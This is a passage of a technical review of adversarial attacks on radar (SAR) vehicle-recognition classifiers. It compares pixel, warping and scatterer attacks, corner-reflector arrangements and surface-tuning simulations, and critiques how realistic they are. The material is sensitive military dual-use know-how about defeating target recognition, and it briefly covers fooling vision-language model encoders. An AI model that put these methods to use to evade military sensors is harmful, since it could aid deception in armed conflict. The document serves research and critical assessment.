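The success rate behind that average varies widely between vehicles. In one run, the pattern fooled ResNet50 on 670 of 1,000 images, 100 from each class. It succeeded on all 100 images of the 2S1 howitzer but on only one of the 100 images of the T-72. The researchers found that a universal pattern pushes images towards a few favoured labels, including BMP-2 for all eight networks and T-72 for seven. Images that already belong to a favoured class tend to stay there. Despite its 67% success rate, the attack would therefore do almost nothing to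 disguise a T-72 from this classifier, and much of that rate may come from trucks and bulldozers that the classifier now mistakes for armoured vehicles.

Peng and colleagues (2022) also tested uniform random noise of the same strength as the universal pattern. In the same run, the pattern fooled ShuffleNetV2 on 76.6% of images and the noise fooled it on 72.9%. For DenseNet121 the figures were 79.6% and 62.9%. The gap was much larger for ResNet50, at 67.0% and 2.6%, and for AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, at 38.3% and 0%. Nearly all of the attack's apparent success on ShuffleNetV2 could therefore reflect a network that fails under any disturbance, so success rates reported without a noise control can be misleading.

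### The ten-network comparison

Ruan and colleagues compared several kinds of change to the image on ten networks and seven vehicle classes. The table shows the percentage of images each network misclassified, averaged over the classes.

| Network | No attack | Random | Universal | Patch | Optimised surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.54 | 5.36 | 52.26 | 30.24 | 74.67 |
| GoogLeNet | 3.45 | 4.01 | 31.98 | 20.04 | 68.25 |
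| VGG16 | 2.50 | 3.26 | 14.41 | 18.33 | 63.05 |
| ResNet50 | 1.99 | 2.10 | 72.06 | 29.92 | 76.75 |
| InceptionV3 | 5.44 | 3.45 | 46.55 | 35.16 | 59.96 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.83 | 2.70 | 60.83 | 19.13 | 65.82 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 65.87 | 19.88 | 75.64 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 1.75 | 2.18 | 70.28 | 14.45 | 82.52 |
| Vision Transformer | 1.11 | 1.39 | 16.35 | 19.60 | 15.24 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.60 | 0.95 | 25.91 | 31.14 | 30.99 |

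The attacks in the different columns are not equally free to change the image. A universal perturbation may alter the whole image, while a patch replaces one small part of it. The last column covers the method in *SAR-SPA* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which is based on the target's scattering properties. It changes how strongly the surfaces of a simulated vehicle reflect and then simulates a new radar image, instead of editing the original file. This is in effect a simulated physical attack, so its high rates cannot show that it is a better way of editing pixels.

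The "random" column may not be a control for the universal perturbation. Its figures are 2.10% against 72.06% for the universal perturbation on ResNet50, and 1.39% against 16.35% on the Vision Transformer. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, uses "random" to mean random changes to the vehicle's simulated surface. If the survey uses the word the same way, the column is a control for the surface attack, and the comparison has no pixel-noise control. The 2022 results for ShuffleNetV2 and DenseNet121 are a reason not to assume that such noise would have been harmless.

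The images are probably simulated as well. Nearly all the per-class results are multiples of 1/360, which fits one image for every degree of aspect angle, whereas MSTAR has at most 274 test images per class. A surface attack also needs a computer model of the vehicle.

Such figures can vary widely between papers. In the earlier paper, universal perturbations caused ResNet50 to misclassify fewer than 5% of images on average over six classes. In the survey, the figure for the same network and the same kind of attack is 72%. A difference in attack strength could explain the gap, since raising the perturbation limit in the 2022 experiments increased the success rate on ResNet50 from 32.5% to 81.4%.

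The table does not establish that transformers resist attack, because low success for one universal perturbation may mean only that the pattern suits that network badly. VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, resisted the universal perturbation slightly better than the Vision Transformer did. When Zhang and colleagues used PGD to compute a separate perturbation for each image, they fooled their Vision Transformer 72.3% of the time, close to the average for all eight of their networks.

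### Changing only the target

Cui and colleagues point out that changes to the shadow or background speckle may be inconsistent with how a SAR forms its image. Some researchers therefore confine the perturbation to the vehicle, which often occupies a quarter of the image or less. Others make the perturbation sparse by limiting how many pixels the attack may change instead of how much each pixel may change. The attacker then has to choose which pixels to alter as well as how to alter them, and this search can be slow. Wan, Liu and colleagues mainly aimed to speed it up in *Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition*.

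The most extreme attack changes only one pixel. Ruan and colleagues report results for five networks, with and without a mask that keeps the chosen pixel on the target. On average, the networks misclassified 2.6% of images with no attack, 16.8% under attack without the mask, and 8.8% under attack with it. Much of the difference between the two attacks comes from GoogLeNet, whose error rate fell from 35.6% to 8.3% with the mask. On most of the networks, changing one pixel had little effect, whether or not the pixel had to be on the target.

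Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery*, developed a sparse attack that stays closer to radar physics. Their software separates the bright target from the darker background with a brightness threshold and tidies the outline. It then places artificial scattering centres inside the outline and searches for the positions and amplitudes that disturb the classifier most. The search uses differential evolution, which combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The amplitudes are limited to the range that the radar could record.

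The attack changed only a small number of pixels and succeeded 35.81% of the time on average across ten convolutional and transformer networks. The researchers then simulated the radar echo to check that the perturbation was consistent with the imaging chain. Most work on image files does not check whether any echo could have produced the altered image. However, an echo simulation can include a point with any position and amplitude, so it does not show that someone could build and mount an object that behaves like that point from more than one aspect angle.

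### Warping the image

SRAW, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, moves parts of the image instead of adding to their brightness. It divides the image into a three-by-three grid, with the vehicle in the middle cell and the background in the other eight, and puts a control point at the centre of each cell. Moving these points bends the whole image smoothly.

The attacker chooses only 18 numbers, a horizontal and a vertical shift for each of the nine points. At each step, the software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these shifts, averages it over several warped versions of the image, and adds a share of the previous step's direction to smooth the updates. It then cuts back any shift that exceeds its limit. The limit is tight for the centre point and looser for the other eight, so that the vehicle keeps its shape while the ground around it bends.

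SRAW's average success rate was 78.6%, compared with 74.1% for the best of the eight other methods Zhang and colleagues tried. SRAW's rate on individual networks ranged from 70.6% on ConvNeXt to 85.9% on the Swin Transformer. They also report that SRAW's images resemble the originals most closely on two of three measures. One is structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. SRAW scored 0.57 and PGD 0.51, so both altered the images considerably. On the third measure, peak signal-to-noise ratio, SRAW did worse than PGD, with a typical change of about 8 grey levels against 7. Because the size of the change also differs, a lead of a few points in success rate is hard to attribute to warping itself.

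### Pixel limits and stealth

Researchers borrowed the small pixel limit from work on photographs, where it roughly approximates what a viewer would overlook. It is poorly suited to radar. If the grey level is proportional to the echo's amplitude, an increase of 16 levels takes a bright pixel on the vehicle from 200 to 216, a change of 8%. In the shadow, which the beam doesn't reach, the same increase can take a pixel from 4 to 20, five times the amplitude and 25 times the power. A pixel at level 4 can decrease by only four levels. If the software first converts the image to a logarithmic scale, with 60 dB spread over the grey levels, 16 levels correspond to about 3.8 dB everywhere, so the same limit permits a different set of changes.

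In open ground, speckle hides the perturbation from view. In theory, the speckle in a single radar image gives the amplitude a standard deviation of 52% of the mean. A meadow with an average level of 40 therefore varies by about 21 levels from pixel to pixel without any attack, and a viewer would not notice a further change of 16 levels.

A change to the image that is too small to see may still be one that the radar could not have recorded. The echo of a single point spreads over neighbouring pixels in a shape that the radar's bandwidth and flight path determine. If the pixels are finer than the resolution, the radar could not have recorded a pattern in which one pixel is raised and the next is lowered. A statistical check might find this pattern even if an analyst did not. Limiting how much each pixel can change also excludes changes that are easy to make in the field. For example, a metal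 reflector can turn a dark pixel white, a change of 200 levels or more.

Some researchers have replaced the limit on perturbation size with measures of similarity. In *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, Su, Quan and Cai (2025) searched for the best compromise between misleading the classifier and preserving the image. They measured resemblance with LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal features of a neural network and gives 0 for identical ones. They used an object detector to find the strength at which perturbations became noticeable. Their compromise cut classification accuracy to 28.81% at an LPIPS of 0.407. The LPIPS scale comes from human judgements of ordinary photographs, so a given value may not mean the same to someone who reads radar images.

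Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *基于频域多目标优化的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法*, altered a single frequency component, which adds a faint, regular texture to the whole image. They report a similarity above 99%. They also report figures of 90.39% for VGG16 and 71.43% for AConvNet on images of the T-62, but these appear to be the networks' confidence in the wrong answer rather than success rates.

### Background clues

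All the MSTAR images of a class show one vehicle on one patch of ground, so a network can learn to identify a class from its ground. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this effect by training some networks on images with the vehicle blacked out and others on the vehicle alone. The tests used ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pre-trained on photographs, and SARATR-X, which was pre-trained on about 180,000 SAR images. They also covered ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of terrain. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

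| Test | Chance | ConvNeXt, full image | ConvNeXt, no vehicle | ConvNeXt, vehicle only | SARATR-X, full image | SARATR-X, no vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 10.0 | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 79.2 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar terrain | 2.5 | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 91.3 | 67.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new terrain | 2.5 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 16.8 | 6.0 |

For the MSTAR result in the "no vehicle" column, Shaya blacked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of a 128 × 128 image. The network still classified the missing vehicle correctly nearly three-quarters of the time from the remaining 16-pixel border. Shaya adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels. Scaling the image to its brightest point would have let the vehicle's brightness affect the background.

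In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much eight classifiers trained on complete images rely on the background when the vehicle is visible. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background clutter, and recorded the score for the correct class with every combination of the three present or replaced by weak noise. From these scores they calculated each region's Shapley value, which is the average amount the region adds to the score over all the orders in which the regions could be restored. Clutter contributed between 27% and 50% of the total. It contributed more than the vehicle in four of the eight networks, including the most accurate one, ConvNeXt-Tiny.

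One of the clues is the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to that of the ground, which differs between classes and is similar in the training and test images. When Li, Yang and colleagues randomised this ratio within the same narrow range for every class, the contribution of clutter fell, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

Reliance on the background may partly explain why the classifiers are fragile. If a network bases its answer partly on the texture of grass, editing the grass can change that answer. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The one-pixel attack lost more than half its effect when it was restricted to the target, and Kim and colleagues found that background perturbations transferred to other networks far more often than perturbations of the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues designed SRAW around the same idea, with most of the bending in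 the background.

Other evidence shows that background clues cannot be the whole cause. The amplitude-modulation attack perturbs only the target and still succeeds about a third of the time. Cui and colleagues changed only the vehicle's surface, though they suspect that networks that overfit background speckle react more strongly to the new contrast with the ground. Classifiers of ordinary photographs, which were not trained on MSTAR, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Some of the effect of perturbing the background may also come from its larger area. Training one network on complete images and another on vehicles alone, then attacking both through the same vehicle pixels, would test the role of background clues directly. Neither Shaya nor Li, Yang and colleagues attacked their networks.

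It is clearer that the background can cause failures without any attacker. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to 50–60% when they replaced the clutter in the test images. On ATRNet-STAR, new terrain alone left ConvNeXt with 22.8% accuracy, and removing the background raised this to 30.8%. So if a tester parks a vehicle on unfamiliar ground, adds a countermeasure and sees the classifier fail, the ground may be the main cause.

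### Large pre-trained models

SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on a large collection of radar images, seems to rely more on the background than ConvNeXt does. It first learned to fill in hidden parts of SAR images, and Shaya then trained it to classify vehicles. It matched ConvNeXt on complete MSTAR images but was almost 6 points more accurate when the vehicle was removed. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that learning to fill in hidden parts teaches a model a great deal about terrain. SARATR-X did worse than ConvNeXt on new terrain, although it does better than ConvNeXt in the dataset's own benchmark.

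None of this measures resistance to adversarial perturbations, and published attacks on large SAR models are hard to find. A model's size and pre-training are not evidence that it is robust.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, have drawn more attention from attackers. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows an attack that makes such a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. The attack targets only the image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. It adjusts the pixels until the tank's numbers resemble those of the chosen object. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, but may be able to download them, because many systems reuse public encoders. The same would apply to a military recogniser built on a public SAR model, except that further training changes the weights, so the public version would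 be only a surrogate for the one in use.

*GeoThreat* (2026) extends these attacks to vision-language models for remote sensing, using perturbations designed to transfer between models. Remote sensing includes aerial photographs as well as radar, so an overall success rate should not be applied to SAR. These models may also not be ready for use in radar target recognition. In Shaya's early tests on MSTAR, features from two such models, one of them adapted to SAR, performed much worse than ordinary trained networks.

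### What carries over to the scene

An attacker who can only act on the scene may succeed more often than one who can edit every pixel of the image file, if the size of those edits is limited. With a limit of 16 levels, the file attack can't reproduce the effect of a metal reflector, which may change a pixel by 200, but it can make thousands of small changes that no object could produce. Because each attacker has options the other lacks, neither a high nor a low success rate on files establishes whether a physical attack will work.

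A network's resistance to edited pixels may be a poor guide to its resistance to physical changes in the target. Of ten networks tested, VGG16 was the hardest to fool with a universal perturbation, which succeeded 14% of the time, but changes to the simulated vehicle's surface fooled it 63% of the time.

Timing is another obstacle, because gradient attacks and SRAW start from the finished image, while a physical attacker has to act before the radar records it. A universal perturbation avoids this problem but must still work under unseen speckle. Peng and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this by multiplying perturbed images by random noise, the usual mathematical model of speckle. In the run described earlier, the average success rate over the eight networks fell from 62% to 47%. The pattern was still aligned with the image pixel for pixel, which an attacker on the ground could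 not achieve.

File attacks show that a small change to an image can make a classifier with 99% accuracy give a wrong answer. This gives an attacker who cannot edit the file a reason to look for a physical change with the same effect. Ruan and colleagues use the term pseudo-physical for attacks that use the mathematics of radar scattering but still edit the finished image. To go further, a researcher has to put the change into the radar echo, form a new image and count the errors again. The 35.81% rate reported by Li, Cui and colleagues is for altered images, and they used the echo simulation to check plausibility. A field commander would be more interested in the rate after image formation, with new speckle and from directions that the attack was not designed for.

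## Radar reflectors placed on or near the target

An attacker who cannot edit the image file can still put objects into the scene, and the radar records their echoes together with the target's. Most studies of this attack use corner reflectors, which are metal plates set at right angles that send a radar wave back towards its source. A trihedral, which has three such plates, shows up in a SAR image as a bright point. It needs no power and transmits nothing. Armed forces also use corner reflectors as decoys, but in these studies the aim is to change the label a classifier gives a real vehicle.

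The attacker chooses the position, orientation and size of a few reflectors instead of thousands of pixel values. The studies differ mainly in how much of the physics of radar image formation they simulate.

### The scattering-centre model

When the wavelength is much shorter than the target, the target's echo is close to the sum of the echoes from a limited number of scattering centres. The attributed scattering centre model describes each of them as a function of the frequency f and the viewing angle φ:

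E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f_c)^α · exp[−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] · sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ₀)] · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

Here A is the amplitude, f_c is the radar's centre frequency, c is the speed of light, j is the imaginary unit, and sinc u is (sin u)/u. The first exponential is the phase delay due to the scattering centre's position, x along the line of sight and y across it. The exponent α describes how the echo changes with frequency, and is 1 for a trihedral and 0 for a sphere. L is the scattering centre's length, φ₀ is the direction it faces, and γ describes how the echo changes gradually with angle.

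The longer the reflector, the more exactly the attacker must know the radar's direction. For a flat strip one metre long and a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, the sinc term falls to zero when sin(φ − φ₀) = λ/2L = 0.016, so the strip is bright only within 0.9 degrees of the perpendicular. In the model, a trihedral has L = 0, so the term stays at 1, and a real trihedral returns a strong echo over about a quarter of the circle.

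The software turns the model into an image by calculating E over the radar's range of frequencies and viewing angles, resampling the values onto a rectangular grid and applying an inverse Fourier transform.

### Searching for the worst scatterers

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, based an attack called SMGAA on this model. For each image, SMGAA starts with 100 random sets of scatterers on the vehicle or in its shadow, then adjusts their parameters for up to 90 steps, following the sign of the gradient with a random step size. It occasionally keeps a change that weakens the attack, which helps it escape local optima.

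The researchers had full access to the weights of the eight classifiers they attacked, and used 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight had classified correctly. They also tested whether the attack still worked after simple filters smoothed the images. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with the pixel attack PGD for comparison.

| Attack | No filter | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
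| One scatterer | 53.7 | 43.0 | 40.1 |
| Two scatterers | 77.1 | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| Three scatterers | 87.2 | 70.4 | 62.7 |
| PGD | 53.8 | 12.1 | 7.6 |

The first column puts PGD at a disadvantage because the researchers limited it to about 1.4 of 255 grey levels per pixel, to match the average change that three scatterers cause. Filtering gives a more informative comparison. It removed most of PGD's success but only about a fifth to a quarter of the success of three scatterers, because bright points survive smoothing better than PGD's faint pattern does.

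Other results from the same study suggest that the headline rates would be hard to match with a real reflector. In a smaller test with one scatterer, long scatterers such as strips and edges succeeded 57.5% of the time, compared with about 22% for point-like ones. SMGAA allowed lengths of up to five pixels, or about a metre, and a scatterer that long would work only when viewed from within about a degree of the right direction. An attacker who can't predict the radar's flight path that well would have to use the less effective point-like kind.

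A single scatterer also succeeded more often when the search began on the vehicle or in its shadow (45.6%) than when it began in the background (20.9%). The most sensitive places were mainly in the shadow and along the vehicle's sides. The radar beam doesn't reach a reflector in the shadow, so real reflectors can't reproduce some of SMGAA's best solutions.

The method also adds the scatterers to the magnitude image, which leaves out interference where they overlap the vehicle. The paper justifies this by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but that argument applies only to complex-valued images.

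SMGAA normally kept each scatterer no brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle. When the researchers raised this cap by 1 decibel, or 12% in amplitude, the success rate of attacks with one scatterer rose from 45.6% to 76.9%. They attribute the increase to the usual practice of dividing every image by its brightest pixel, which lets one strong reflector darken the whole vehicle. A recogniser that scales images differently might respond quite differently to the same reflector.

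The attack was much weaker when the attacker didn't have the target network's weights. Three scatterers designed on one network fooled the others 25.7% of the time on average. The attacker also can't choose which wrong class the network predicts, since images of each vehicle mostly ended up in the same two to five wrong classes.

### Keeping the scatterers on the vehicle

In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023), Ye, Kannan and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory addressed the shadow problem by requiring every scatterer to lie on the target. They give two reasons besides the fact that the radar beam does not reach the shadow. The shadow moves when the radar's direction changes, and a scatterer fixed to a vehicle travels with it.

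Their software maximises the classifier's loss plus a score for position:

L(f(x′), y) + (w/N) Σ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here x′ is the image with N scatterers added, and w is the weight of the score S. S is constant across the vehicle and drops steeply outside it. A scatterer can therefore move anywhere on the vehicle to raise the loss without changing its score, but if it drifts off, the drop in S pushes it back.

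In tests on 100 MSTAR images and nine classifiers, this attack succeeded clearly more often than SMGAA. However, the researchers deleted every scatterer outside the vehicle before scoring, and SMGAA was not designed to keep its scatterers on the vehicle. The comparison shows that many of SMGAA's solutions depend on scatterers outside the vehicle. A comparison of the two search methods would have required applying the same restriction to SMGAA from the start.

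"On the target" here means inside the target's outline in the image, not necessarily attached to the hull. SAR places a raised point closer to the radar than its true ground position, because the echo from the top of an object returns sooner. At a viewing angle of 75 degrees from the vertical, a point two metres up shifts by about half a metre, or nearly two pixels at a spacing of 0.3 metres. At 45 degrees it shifts by two metres. Peng and colleagues found that their scatterers tolerated errors along the line of sight less well than errors across it, so this shift is in the more harmful direction. Ye and colleagues considered only fixed viewing directions and stationary targets, and they leave a three-dimensional model to future work.

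### Tuning a reflector's surface

Simulations can also vary a reflector's material. In a simulated experiment by Ruan and colleagues, a classifier had to tell a T-72 tank from a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle.

| Change to the scene | Average score for T-72 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | – |
| Adding corner reflectors | 0.852 | 12.2% |
| Changing their reflection coefficient | 0.727 | 15.6% |
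| Changing their scattering coefficient | 0.263 | 72.2% |
| Changing their surface roughness | 0.165 | 85.6% |

The rates match 11, 14, 65 and 77 images out of 90, so the experiment was probably small. It appears to be the one in *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2023), where accuracy on simulated images falls from 100% to the same 14.4%. The team first chose the scatterers' positions and sizes using a network that shows which regions a classifier relies on. Software then adjusted the scatterers' electromagnetic, structural and texture settings step by step.

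Whether anyone could build the tuned reflectors is doubtful. A later attack from the same group, SAR-AE-SFP, uses a program called RaySAR, which traces radar waves as if they were rays of light. It calculates the mirror-like and the diffuse part of an echo as

I_s = F_s (N·H)^(1/F_r) and I_d = F_d I₀ (N·L)^F_b

N is the direction the surface faces, L points towards the radar, and H lies halfway between the incoming and outgoing rays. I₀ is the strength of the incoming signal. The software can change the reflection coefficient F_s, the scattering coefficient F_d, the roughness F_r and the brightness factor F_b one at a time.

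These properties can't be controlled independently in metal. A surface is smooth to radar if its bumps are lower than about an eighth of the wavelength, or somewhat higher if the beam arrives at a slant. In the X-band this limit is 4 to 7 millimetres, so changing the roughness noticeably requires bumps of that size on the plates. Plates this rough no longer reflect like mirrors, and a trihedral needs three mirror-like reflections to produce its strong echo. A passive surface also can't return more energy than it receives, so stronger diffuse scattering leaves less energy for mirror-like reflection.

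Someone could certainly build a rough plate or coat one with an absorber, but nobody has shown that a real surface matches the values the software found at every frequency in the radar's band and from every relevant angle. Of the four results, only the 12.2% comes close to describing ordinary reflectors. The 85.6% has been shown only in simulation, since nobody has yet built a reflector to match those values and measured its echo.

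### Changing the vehicle's own surface

SAR-AE-SFP, by Cui and colleagues, changes how the surface of a simulated vehicle reflects radar instead of adding objects. The vehicle consists of thousands of small triangles, and the attack mixes each triangle's reflection and scattering coefficients with those of the surrounding ground, which dims the vehicle by different amounts in different places. The simulator provides no gradient, so the software slightly changes one-twentieth of the triangles at a time, simulates the images again and estimates the gradient from the change in the loss.

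The researchers tested the attack on a ResNet50 network, using images of six vehicles taken at every 10 degrees of aspect angle. It succeeded on all images of the BRDM-2, 97% of the 2S1, 86% of the ZIL-131, 83% of the T-72, 19% of the ZSU-234 and none of the BTR-60. The researchers attribute the failure on the BTR-60 to its distinctive outline and texture. Random values for the same settings fooled the network on 11% of the 2S1 images and no images of the other vehicles, so the optimisation contributed to the attack's success.

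The researchers then tested the T-72's altered surface from all 360 directions, including those between the directions used to design it. Across ten networks, the attack succeeded 84.17% of the time for aspect angles from 0 to 59 degrees and 48.00% from 120 to 179 degrees. The classifiers were trained only on simulated images and reached 100% accuracy on other simulated images. Neither the training nor the attack included real clutter, dirt or variation between vehicles of the same type.

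*SAR-PATT* (2024) also uses RaySAR but works backwards from the image. RaySAR records where each ray hits the vehicle and how much it adds to the image. The attack first changes these contributions to fool the classifier. It then finds which triangle of the vehicle's 3D model each changed ray hit and searches for the scattering coefficient that would reproduce the change. When rays that hit the same triangle need different changes, the attack uses the largest one.

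This translation to the vehicle's surface only slightly reduced the average success rate over six networks for a simulated car, from 99.02% to 97.87%. For a jeep made of fewer triangles, the rate fell from 77.14% to 67.02%. The paper calls the second figure in each pair the result "in the physical world", but these results came from the simulator.

Two features of the experiment make even the simulated result hard to interpret. The researchers added a simulated car, jeep and van to ten classes of measured MSTAR images, then attacked only these three. A network can partly recognise such classes by features peculiar to simulated images, and an attack may succeed by disturbing those features. The software also computes a separate surface for every image, though a real vehicle can't change its surface between views. The researchers leave a single surface that works from several views to future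 work.

To build a physical version, the paper suggests using radar-absorbing materials where the coefficient should fall and corner reflectors where it should rise. The triangles that need changing are scattered over the vehicle, and the researchers want to group them in future work, which would make a physical version easier to build.

### One arrangement for every direction

All the reflector attacks so far assume that the attacker knows where the radar will be. SAIPAS, by Lemeire and colleagues, drops this assumption. The attacker still has the classifier's weights and the radar's specifications, but must use one fixed arrangement of trihedrals for all radar directions.

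The software chooses two ground coordinates and a tilt for each of the m reflectors, and a compass direction for the first. The others face directions spaced equally around the circle, so four reflectors that each cover 90 degrees can cover all of it. With four reflectors, the search involves only 13 numbers.

To calculate a trihedral's echo, the simulation adds up fifteen paths between its plates: three with a single bounce, six with two and six with three. The echo then passes through the same processing as a real one. The software adds the simulated image of the reflectors to the measured image of the vehicle, which assumes that no wave travels between them. The search maximises the average loss over N viewing directions:

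(1/N) Σ L(f(O(S, θₙ, φₙ) + O(R, θₙ, φₙ)), y)

O(S, θₙ, φₙ) is the measured image of the vehicle from direction n, where θₙ is the angle from the vertical and φₙ is the azimuth. O(R, θₙ, φₙ) is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same direction.

Averaging allows the search to trade worse results in difficult directions for better results in others. The loss also keeps growing after an image has been misclassified, so some of the search effort goes into making the classifier more confident in its errors instead of causing more errors.

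Lemeire and colleagues designed an arrangement of trihedral reflectors for each MSTAR class, using one image about every 10 degrees, and tested it on the remaining images. Each trihedral had 0.3-metre edges. The table gives average success rates against AConvNet.

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, optimised | 69.1% |
| Four, with fixed orientations and optimised positions | 59.8% |
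| Four, designed from one image every 90 degrees | 37.0% |
| Four, placed at random | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | 40.7% |
| Eight, optimised | 82.2% |

Three reflectors cover only three-quarters of the circle, which alone would reduce the rate from 69.1% to about 52%. The actual rate was 11 points below that. With eight reflectors, at least two are visible to the radar from any direction.

The random arrangements test whether any bright points would have the same effect. Randomising the tilt as well as the position weakens this control, because the model omits a trihedral's echo outside a 90-degree range of tilt. If the researchers drew the tilt evenly from all allowed values, a random reflector would be invisible about 44% of the time to a radar looking from 75 degrees off the vertical. Correcting for this raises 7.4% to about 13%, which is still far below 69.1%, so the choice of position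 clearly matters. A better control would use well-aimed reflectors at random positions close to the vehicle.

The success rate also depends on the search method. With the same number of trials, four general-purpose algorithms reached between 35.0% and 63.6%, and tuning the best one raised its rate to 69.1%. With a better search, four reflectors might exceed 69.1% in this simulation.

The average success rate does not show how much a defender gains from having several images. If the attack's success on each of three images from well-separated directions were independent, it would fool the classifier on all three only about a third of the time (0.691³ = 0.33). Otherwise, at least one label would be correct, although the operator would still have to work out which.

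The arrangements also fooled some networks they were not designed on. The 76.9% transfer rate given earlier is for arrangements designed on AConvNet and tested on AlexNet, which they fooled more often than AConvNet itself. Arrangements designed on the other surrogates succeeded less often when tested on a different network, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool whichever surrogate the researchers used. All five networks were convolutional and were trained on MSTAR, so the test provides little evidence about recognisers with a different design or training data.

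Lemeire and colleagues decline to compare their rates directly with those of earlier reflector attacks because each study models and limits its reflectors differently. They note, however, that the earlier studies assume a known direction. The comparable case in SAIPAS is the single reflector, which reached 99.2% when the attacker knew the exact angle.

### Where the simulation departs from a real vehicle

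SAIPAS does not model waves that bounce between a reflector and the hull. A trihedral next to steel plates would produce such echoes, and they would appear in the image at places the optimisation didn't account for. A reflector mounted on the vehicle also covers part of it, but the simulation leaves the echo of the covered part in the image.

Shadows are probably a more serious omission. Lemeire and colleagues criticise SMGAA for placing scatterers in the shadow, but their own simulation doesn't model shadows, and they acknowledge that it may overestimate the range of directions from which a reflector is visible. When the radar beam arrives at 75 degrees from the vertical, a vehicle 2.5 metres high hides a 0.3-metre reflector on the ground up to 8 metres behind it. If a reflector faces a radar on the far side of the vehicle, the simulation still adds its full echo to the image. Since the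 shadow was among the most sensitive regions in SMGAA's tests, the search may have benefited from bright points that no radar would record.

Putting the reflector on the roof would avoid the shadow but cause a different error. The simulation gives the reflector's position as two ground coordinates with no height, so it leaves out the shift towards the radar that height causes. The direction of this shift changes as the radar moves around the vehicle, so no single correction to the ground position can cancel it. The search also ignores the vehicle's shape, and Lemeire and colleagues warn that a computed position may block an optical sensor or a moving part. If the reflectors are on the ground, the crew has to arrange them again each time the vehicle moves.

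The test images are also very similar to the design images, because MSTAR covers the single scene of each class at such closely spaced angles that most test images lie within a few degrees of one used in the search. For the 2S1, the success rate was 72.9% on the design images and 71.0% on the test images. This small gap shows that the arrangement works between the directions it was designed for, but not that it would work on another 2S1 with different equipment on its hull and different ground beneath it.

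Most of these images were also in the classifier's training set, because AConvNet was trained on 70% of the dataset and Lemeire and colleagues wanted dense coverage of all angles. This overlap could lower the attack's success rate, because networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on. It could also raise it, because the reflector arrangement may exploit details that the network memorised from that one scene.

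### Brightness, and the risk of being noticed

The radar cross-section of an object measures how strong an echo it sends back. For a trihedral with square plates of edge a, the peak value is

σ = 12πa⁴/λ² = 12π × (0.3 m)⁴ / (0.03125 m)² ≈ 310 m²

A metal sphere would need a diameter of about 20 metres to return as much as the trihedral. The trihedral's radar cross-section is proportional to the fourth power of its edge length, so halving the edge reduces the cross-section to a sixteenth, or about 20 m².

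If each square metre of grass has a cross-section of 0.05 m², a patch of 0.3 by 0.3 metres has 0.0045 m², and the reflector's echo is about 70,000 times as strong. The processing that Lemeire and colleagues simulate reduces the ripples on either side of a bright point to at most a thousandth of the point's power, so the strongest ripples next to this reflector could still be 70 times as strong as the echo from the grass. On a display with enough dynamic range, the reflector would look like a small cross with a very bright centre. Radar engineers use trihedrals as calibration markers because they are easy to find.

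Lemeire and colleagues treat MSTAR's brightness scale as arbitrary, so their simulation sets the reflector's strength relative to the vehicles instead of using this absolute value. The reflector's peak is half the brightest pixel of a vehicle, averaged over the classes at their brightest angles. If a real reflector has a radar cross-section of 310 m², this choice implies that the vehicles' brightest points have about 620 m², or twice that if the pixel values are amplitudes rather than powers. Calibrated measurements of the vehicles could show whether this is realistic.

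If the vehicles are dimmer than in the simulation, a real 0.3-metre reflector would stand out more than the simulated one. If the recogniser divides each image by its brightest pixel, the reflector would also darken the vehicle more. That might help the attack, as it did in SMGAA's test with a higher cap, but the reflector would be more obvious to a human analyst. A smaller reflector could restore the simulated ratio of reflector to vehicle brightness, but the attacker would first need to know the vehicle's absolute brightness.

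Lemeire and colleagues argue that stealth matters less in radar images than in photographs, because people find radar images hard to read and probably rely on software. This is plausible if the analyst checks only the final label. They also concede that eight reflectors are less stealthy than four. A more basic problem is that none of the reflector experiments here included a detector, so they don't show that reflectors could hide a vehicle, and adding strong echoes to a vehicle is unlikely to make it harder to find.

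### Flight tests

Lemeire and colleagues write that the literature contains no validated flight test of a physical attack on SAR recognition, and that every evaluation in the field is still a simulation. The version of their paper that makes this statement cites material accessed in October 2026. The statement covers published research and can't rule out classified trials.

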